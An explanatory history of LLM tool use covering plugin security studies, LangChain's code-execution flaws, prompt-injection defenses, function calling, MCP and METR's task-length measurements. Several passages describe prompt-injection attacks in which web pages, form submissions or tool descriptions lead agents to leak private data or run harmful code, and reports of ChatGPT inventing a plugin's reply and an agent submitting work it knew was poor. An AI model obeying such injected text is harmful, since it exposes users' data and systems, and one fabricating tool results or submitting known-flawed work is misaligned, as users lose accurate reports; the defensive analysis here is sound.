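Iqbal and colleagues collected the manifests and API specifications of 268 plugins on June 6, 2023. They listed ways in which plugins, users and the platform could harm each other, then looked for plugins with the necessary capabilities. When a plugin's feature looked risky, they installed the plugin and tried the feature. The table gives their main counts.

| Between | Possible harm | Plugins |
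|---|---|---|
| Plugins and users | Taking over the user's computer | 2 |
| Plugins and users | Taking over the user's account with another service | 27 |
| Plugins and users | Collecting too much personal data | 35 |
| Plugins and users | Manipulating the user | 37 |
| Plugins and ChatGPT | Taking control of the conversation | 6 |
| Two plugins | Intercepting requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
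| Two plugins | Intercepting all requests on a topic | 14 |

These figures measure what plugins could do and are not evidence of bad intentions. Iqbal and colleagues point out that bugs or careless design may explain many of the cases. ChatSSHPlug, which let ChatGPT manage servers, asked users for their passwords or private keys. PDF Exporter sent conversations to its developer's server to turn them into PDF files, and in the researchers' test it sent login details too. The store also contained two plugins called Upskillr with identical code but different owners.

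Yan and colleagues studied the 1,038 plugins in the store that November. They found that 173 (17%) had broken access control, meaning that a service fails to check properly who may do what, and that 368 (35%) could leak their developers' credentials. For 271 plugins (26%), the link to the legal documents led to nothing users could read.

All three errors are familiar from other websites and app stores, and they have ordinary remedies. A server can check every request, a developer can keep keys out of public files, and a store can test links automatically.

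Other faults came from the language model. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction to always reply in English. With AMZPRO enabled, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English even though it never called the plugin. The plugin's description was part of the prompt, so it affected the whole conversation. Expedia's description included an instruction, partly in capital letters, to use its plugin for any travel question. ChatGPT did so without asking the user, although two other travel plugins were enabled.

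ChatGPT also seems to have invented a plugin's reply. When Iqbal and colleagues asked for shoes from two shopping plugins, ChatGPT returned the same products for both. One of the shops, Tira, sells beauty and health products, and the links to the shoes attributed to it did not work.

The platform has to fix these faults because it controls what text goes into the prompt and which tool calls are carried out. Plugin developers could not have prevented them by securing their servers. Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That may be true of OpenAI's own servers, but many of the risks were to users.

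The two groups sometimes overlap. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) matches language-model risks with known weaknesses in web software. One example is an online shop that loads another company's chatbot through an external script. Trusting outside code is an old problem, but here a compromised component can change the model's behavior as well as run harmful code.

### Model-written code in LangChain

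LangChain's LLM Math tool repeated an old error by passing the model's code to Python's `exec()` function, which runs any program with the same permissions as the application. Attackers could exploit this in a new way, by entering a "math problem" worded so that the model would write harmful code. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes this attack on an imaginary math website, where the resulting code encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. If an agent also searched the web, the malicious wording could come from a web page.

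In April 2023, almost seven months after Goodside's sandbox warning, GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) listed the flaw for LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalog of security flaws.) *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. In August, GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) reported a similar flaw in LangChain's version of PAL, in the functions for math problems and questions about colored objects.

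Other frameworks had the same problem. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) summarizes a study that found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which let an attacker run code remotely. The study also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution.

Restricting LLM Math to numbers and mathematical operations would have removed the danger, because a calculator does not need all of Python. A general Python tool has to run whatever the model writes, so developers can protect it only by limiting what that code can access.

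### What the usual protections stop

A sandbox provides that limit. It would have contained the LangChain attacks, except for damage to anything the developer had placed inside it, but it would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, because ChatGPT ran no code and used only tools the user had enabled.

Iqbal and colleagues therefore suggested isolating the plugins from each other as well, much as browsers isolate websites, and having them exchange information through a fixed protocol. This could have stopped AMZPRO's instruction from affecting the rest of the conversation. But plugins that work together must still exchange some information, which can contain an injection.

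Rehberger mentions a stricter design in which one model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while a second model has tools but never reads that text. An instruction on a web page then cannot trigger a tool call directly. This design is less flexible than ReAct, because the model that chooses the next action cannot read the result of the last one.

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs. If a user lets Zapier write drafts but not send them, an injected instruction cannot make ChatGPT send an email through Zapier. An attacker can still misuse the remaining permissions. In Rehberger's demonstration, permission to read was enough for the theft because ChatGPT could also open web addresses.

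The harness has to enforce these limits, since leaving a tool out of the prompt does not guarantee that the model won't call it. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) shows that models from Anthropic, Google and xAI could call tools the developer had not offered them, in one example a tool named `read_secret`. OpenAI had prevented this by enforcing the permitted format by default. With other models, a harness that runs any function the model names could give an attacker access to tools the developer thought were unavailable.

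User confirmation can stop a harmful action if the user notices it in time. The harness must ask for confirmation, because an injection can tell the model not to ask, as Rehberger's did. The request should show exactly what data will go where. If the harness asks only before actions that change something, tools can still read data without the user's approval, but asking before every tool call would wear users out. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that users cannot be expected to watch every operation.

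### Defenses in 2026

OpenAI describes prompt injection as a challenge for the whole AI industry and expects attackers to keep developing new methods. It trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and automated monitors look for attacks and block them. ChatGPT asks users to approve certain links, and sandboxes limit what code can do. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) deals with private data being put in web addresses, the weakness Rehberger used in 2023.

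Training and monitoring make each attack less likely to succeed, but attackers can try many times. If a defense stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Limiting the damage that a successful injection can do is therefore important.

Willison considers an agent vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". ChatGPT with WebPilot and Zapier had all three. Removing any one would have prevented the theft.

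The trifecta does not cover other damage, such as deleted files, so Willison recommends the Agents Rule of Two. The rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties: reading untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent with only two can still be dangerous. For example, one that reads web pages and can edit a public website could vandalize the site without seeing any private data.

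Coding agents often need all three. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates the risk as high for a coding assistant that can use a terminal, because injected instructions can appear in code comments, bug reports, logs or the output of other tools. When Greshake and colleagues tested Copilot, an injection could only influence a suggestion that the programmer was free to reject, but an assistant with a terminal can run the command itself. The survey recommends sandboxing, least privilege, approval of commands and rules about which code repositories to trust.

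Prompt injection remains a problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that now connects many applications to tools. The security company PromptArmor built a sales agent that used MCP tools to read submissions from an online form, look up customer data in Salesforce and send email through Gmail. Text in a form submission led the agent to email private data to an attacker. The attack closely resembles Rehberger's, and Zapier again supplied one of the connections.

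In that case the malicious text was in the form, and the tools worked properly. An untrusted MCP server (the program that offers the tools) gives an attacker more control, because its operator writes the tool descriptions as well as the results. The model reads the descriptions before it calls any tool, so a server can influence a conversation even if its tools are never called, as AMZPRO did. The operator may also change a description after the user has approved the server, as Iqbal and colleagues had already warned could happen with plugins. The server also receives any data the model sends it, and *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) examines risks from data flowing in both directions. It cites earlier work on "preference manipulation" in MCP, which resembles the problem with Expedia's plugin description.

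OpenAI now rejects plugins whose tools have missing or incorrect labels for what they do. It also tells developers not to request a full conversation history "just in case". These rules apply only to plugins that developers submit to OpenAI for review. If a user connects another MCP server, the labels are only its operator's claims, and a malicious operator can describe a destructive tool as read-only.

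## Function calling, the end of plugins and the Model Context Protocol

In the agent loops of 2022 and early 2023, the model wrote tool calls as ordinary text, and a run could fail because it left out a label or added an explanation. On June 13, 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, which gave developers a separate channel for tool calls. OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to recognize when a function would help and to return the function's name and inputs as JSON.

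### One request in two formats

A developer describes each function in JSON Schema, a standard way to state which fields a piece of JSON may contain and what kind of value each field holds. One of OpenAI's examples is a weather function with two inputs. Its description would look roughly like this:

```
{ "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather in a city",
  "parameters": {
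    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string" },
      "unit": { "type": "string",
                "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"] } },
    "required": ["location"] } }
```

The `enum` keyword lists the permitted values. The table shows how the question "What's the weather like in Boston?" is handled in LangChain's early text format and in function calling.

| Step | LangChain's text format | Function calling |
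|---|---|---|
| The developer describes the tool | `weather: current weather in a city` | the schema above |
| The model requests the tool | `Action: weather` and, on the next line, `Action Input: Boston` | `{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Boston"}}` |
| Software finds the request | a regular expression searches the output | the reply has a separate field for it |
| Software runs the tool | the developer's program | the developer's program |
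| The result goes back | `Observation: 15°C and cloudy`, added to the text | a new message with the function's name and the result |
| The model answers | text after `Final Answer:` | an ordinary reply without a function call |

Function calling follows the same order of steps as ReAct, and the model still doesn't run anything itself. Willison called it "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". Developers no longer needed a regular expression or a stop sequence, because the model is trained to end its output after the call.

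The function doesn't have to exist. In another of OpenAI's examples, the developer gives the model a Wikipedia article and describes a function called `extract_people_data`, which takes a list of names, birthdays and locations. The model returns the list as the function's input, which is all the developer wanted.

On the same day, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a context window of 16,000 tokens, four times the standard size, at twice the price per token. The agent that had to compare five pairs of headphones could now keep all five product pages in it.

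### Constrained decoding

Fine-tuning makes the right format likely but can't guarantee it. Constrained decoding can, because it changes how the software picks each token. Before every pick, the software works out which tokens could continue the output without breaking the schema, and rules out the rest. If *p(t)* is the model's original probability for a permitted token *t*, its new probability is

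```
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all permitted tokens)
```

Suppose a user asks for the temperature in Boston in kelvins. The model has written the call up to the value of `unit`, and gives "kelvin" a probability of 60%, "celsius" 30% and "fahrenheit" 10%. (This example treats each word as one token.) The schema permits only the last two, so their probabilities rise to 75% and 25%. The finished call is valid but has the wrong unit. Without the constraint, the weather function would have rejected "kelvin" with an error message, and the model might have responded by requesting Celsius and converting the result.

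OpenAI introduced constrained decoding for function calls in August 2024. In its own tests with complicated schemas, training alone produced correctly formatted output 93% of the time, and adding the constraint raised this to 100%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, the first with function calling, scored below 40%. Output can still break off if it reaches its length limit.

A schema restricts only the form of a call, so a model can still give the wrong city as the `location`. Constrained decoding would have prevented most of the format errors in *AgentBench*'s database runs. It could also have stopped the models from writing commands that ALFWorld did not offer, if the developer had listed the available commands in the schema at every turn. But a model could still have chosen an available command that did not lead to the goal.

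### Why plugins ended

While developers were adopting function calling, the plugin store struggled to attract regular users. Willison (2023) reported on June 8 that Sam Altman had said plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them in their current form. The remark came from a blog post that its publisher had since taken down. It matched the experience of Willison, who used ChatGPT's browser and code interpreter every day but had not kept using any third-party plugins.

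Willison also quoted Rickard's explanation, "Chat is not the right UX [user experience] for plugins". Rickard argued that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, and people who don't know find it hard to steer the model toward it through chat. His argument fits shopping and travel, where customers like to compare pictures and filter results. It also explains why the code interpreter did better, since few websites let people analyze a spreadsheet with a few clicks.

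Unreliability is another plausible reason. Even when researchers picked the plugins for each question, GPT-4 answered only about 15% of the *GAIA* questions correctly. Users also had to find and enable a plugin before using it. OpenAI did not publish usage figures that could show which problem mattered most.

In November 2023, at its first developer conference, OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users could set up with their own instructions, files and actions. An action connects a GPT to a web API through an OpenAPI specification, which had also been the most important technical part of a plugin. The main change was that users opened a GPT that somebody had prepared for one purpose, with instructions on when and how to use the API, instead of adding up to three plugins to a general chat.

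Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023) reports that OpenAI still supported plugins, but that a member of its developer relations team had hinted they would eventually become GPT actions. The plugin store had stopped accepting new plugins that month.

OpenAI shut down plugins in two steps. From March 19, 2024, users could not install plugins or start new conversations with them, and existing conversations with plugins ended on April 9. *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives these dates and links to the company's help page, and Zapier passed the dates on to users of its plugin. OpenAI has since marked plugins as deprecated in a note on its original announcement.

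OpenAI attributed the decision to the adoption of GPTs by both users and builders. Timms (2026) writes in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* that the GPT Store opened in January 2024 with hundreds of thousands of GPTs, compared with about a thousand plugins. This shows that GPTs were much easier to make, but a GPT doesn't need an action, so the count doesn't show how many people used GPTs to reach outside services. Timms, whose company makes an email tool for ChatGPT and Claude, also points out that users could no longer combine several companies' plugins in one conversation, because each GPT was separate.

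### The Model Context Protocol

GPT actions worked only in ChatGPT, and developers who used function calling still had to write the code that connected each function to a service. As a result, every new data source needed its own custom connection, a problem that Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* described in November 2024. If five applications each need access to 20 services, developers have to write 100 connections. With a common protocol, they add support once to each application and each service, for a total of 25 implementations.

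The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three parts. The host is the application the person uses, such as a chat program or a coding agent. A server offers tools or data. For each server, the host runs a client, which exchanges messages with that server. Willison (2024) explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that, in the first version, the host was Anthropic's Claude Desktop app and the servers were small programs that the app started on the user's computer. The messages used JSON-RPC, an existing format that lets one program call a named procedure in another.

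After connecting, the client requests a list of tools. A server for Willison's Datasette database could offer a single tool, much like his 2023 plugin. In shortened form, the messages to the server (→) and from it (←) would be:

```
→ { "method": "tools/list" }
← { "tools": [ { "name": "query",
                 "description": "Run SQLite queries on Datasette",
                 "inputSchema": { "type": "object",
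                   "properties": {
                     "sql": { "type": "string" } } } } ] }

→ { "method": "tools/call",
    "params": { "name": "query",
                "arguments": {
                  "sql": "SELECT name FROM plugins LIMIT 5" } } }
← { "content": [ { "type": "text",
                   "text": "datasette-dashboards, ..." } ] }
```

The model takes part in this exchange only through the host. Between the first reply and the second request, the host puts the tool's description into the model's context and receives a function call from the model. The client then forwards the name and arguments to the server, and the host adds the result to the context as an observation. MCP therefore standardizes the connection between the harness and the tools without changing the agent loop.

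A server can also offer resources (content that the application may add to the context) and prompts (templates with blanks to fill in). The table compares the first version of MCP with the files behind a ChatGPT plugin.

| | ChatGPT plugin (2023) | MCP, first version (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the description is | in a manifest and an OpenAPI specification on the company's website | in the server's reply to the client |
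| When the application reads it | when the user installs or enables the plugin | after connecting, and again if the list changes |
| What it can describe | requests to a web API | tools, resources and prompts |
| Where the service runs | on a public web server | on the user's computer |
| Format of a request | whatever the company's API requires | the same for every server |
| Login | none, a key, or the user's account | left to each server |
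| Who reviews it | OpenAI, for its store | nobody, unless the host has its own rules |
| Intended application | ChatGPT | any application |

The plugin format was easier for companies that already had a web API, because they needed to add only two files. An MCP server is a program that somebody has to write and run, but it can reach things that have no web address, such as a folder on a laptop or a database inside a company. In March 2025, a revision of MCP added a standard login procedure based on OAuth for servers on the web. Plugins had included one from the start.

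In 2023 OpenAI predicted that open standards would emerge, and a competitor later wrote one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OpenAI's plugin format had already spread beyond ChatGPT. Chase had loaded Klarna's manifest into LangChain, and at its Build conference in May 2023 Microsoft announced that it was adopting OpenAI's plugin standard for Bing Chat and its Copilot products. MCP went further because direct competitors of the company that wrote it adopted it too. Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol* dates OpenAI's adoption to March 2025 and Google's to April. One likely reason they adopted it is that by late 2024 the leading models could all produce structured tool calls, so a single list of tools could serve any of them.

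In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects. This made it easier for competitors to rely on the protocol, since Anthropic could no longer change it alone.

### Apps, and plugins again

OpenAI built its next system for outside services on MCP. In October 2025 it introduced apps in ChatGPT, which can display a map, a list of houses or a playlist inside the conversation, with clickable buttons. Rickard had objected that plugins gave people only a chat window, and apps partly address that objection. The first partners included Canva, a design service, and Expedia, which had also supplied one of the first twelve plugins.

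According to Timms, OpenAI replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory in July 2026, so "plugin" now refers to a different system from the 2023 one. OpenAI has since added plugins for the customer-support service Zendesk and the note-taking program OneNote. Timms's company runs one MCP server, with 47 tools for shared Gmail inboxes, that both ChatGPT and Claude can use. In 2023 the company would have needed a plugin for ChatGPT and a separate integration for Claude.

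Timms considers permissions the other big improvement. Users can now have ChatGPT ask before every action, only before changes, only before important actions, or never. This gives users more control than the 2023 plugins did, although Timms overstates the change by writing that permissions "exist now", as if there had been none before. OpenAI's rules already required confirmation for some actions in 2023, but Rehberger found little sign that the company enforced them.

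### Calling tools from code

A common protocol made it easy to connect dozens of tools, but the name, description and schema of every tool the model might call take up space in its context window. In an example Anthropic gave in November 2025, 58 tools from five MCP servers took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. That is almost seven times the context window of the standard GPT-4 in 2023. If the model is called ten times, it processes about 550,000 tokens of tool descriptions. Model providers charge less for text that has not changed since the last call, but it still occupies the window. Zapier had a smaller version of this problem with Gmail's API in 2022.

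Tool results also take up space in the context. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer's Salesforce record. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript enters the context as the result of the first call, and the model then has to write it out word for word as the input to the second. Anthropic estimated that this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. The model may also make mistakes when copying such a long text.

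The remedy is to give the model a code console, as Goodside had done in 2022, and make the other tools available as functions inside it. The model then writes a short program:

```
text = drive.get_document("sales meeting")
salesforce.update_record("customer 42", notes=text)
print("Copied", len(text), "characters")
```

The program passes the transcript from one service to the other without adding it to the model's context, and the model reads only the line that the program prints. The program can also look up a tool's description when needed, so the harness doesn't have to load every description at the start.

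Anthropic's most quoted figure for this method is a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, or 98.7%. It comes from an illustration of a task that suits the method, so it is closer to a best case than an average. In Anthropic's measurements on complex research tasks, average use fell from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37%. This saving is smaller, presumably because a model doing research has to read much of what it finds.

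The drawback is that the model can't detect anything odd in a result it never reads. If the first line fetches the transcript of the wrong meeting, the program still copies it and prints a line that looks normal. Because the model again writes arbitrary code, developers also need the sandbox that Goodside recommended.

### How long a task can be

Better formats and protocols remove some causes of failure, but they don't show how much work an agent can do. The most widely quoted measure of how much it can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,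 an agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the horizon had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with answers that can be checked, and they estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, because METR had warned that the previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

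The hours measure how long the tasks take people. An agent usually finishes several times faster, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that it worked alone for 27 hours. The individual figures are also uncertain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which are estimates, some from only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes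 were almost equally difficult for the models, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Why half the time is not enough

Nobody would hand a bookkeeping agent the company's accounts if it got them right half the time. How much shorter the tasks must be for a higher success rate depends on the steepness of the curve. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* the steepness, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

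```
success(t) = 1 / ( 1 + (t / h)^k )
```

If *h* = 27 hours and, for illustration, *k* = 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 99% at tasks of about 16 minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore also doesn't mean that every task has an even chance of success. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. As in the *ToolBench* experiments with repeated attempts, many failures have a cause that persists from one attempt to the next.

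METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's measurements, but it suggests that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to ordinary research work.

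METR's update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured dependability separately from success. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on *GAIA* and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, and ran every task five times. If a model completes a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is

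```
consistency = (2p − 1)²
```

A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its users know what to expect. One that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to approach a task, and so vary more from run to run.

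Their overall score also covers robustness to faults and changes, and how well a model can predict its own success. It rose moderately on τ-bench in 24 months, but hardly at all on *GAIA*, even though the models had become much more accurate. Newer models broke fewer of the airline's rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Newer models' stated confidence was also closer to their actual success rate. But on *GAIA* they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which users need to know to decide which answers to check.

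The study covers only two benchmarks, with 26 tasks in the airline simulation. Its newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may be more consistent. Still, the study shows why success rates can rise while people complain that agents are unreliable. If a model completes a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only 33% of the time.

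### Better models or better software?

In 2023 the software around a model could greatly affect its performance, as GPT-4's widely varying ALFWorld scores suggested. Companies have since put a lot of work into coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February, METR (2026) tested whether this work accounts for the longer time horizons.

METR normally uses two simple harnesses of its own, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. Before each step, Triframe calls the model several times to get advice, propose different actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated action. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. To see how far chance could explain the differences, it recalculated the horizons many times on random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in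 14.5%.

The specialized software did not measurably improve these two models' results on METR's tasks. A loop like the one Yao and colleagues described in 2022 did as well as a commercial product, so most of the improvement in time horizons since then has probably come from the models. Some of that improvement is in tool use, which companies now train into the model instead of explaining it in a prompt.

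The result does not show that the software is useless, because Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents had to work alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In METR's early measurements, Opus 4.5 also seemed to do better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 seemed to do better with Triframe, so the choice of harness still has some effect.

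Some of the failures in these runs were already familiar in 2023. Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Another task limited how many times it could query a function, and in several runs it used up most of the queries with a script that did not print the results. GPT-3 had similarly written Python functions that never printed their answers.
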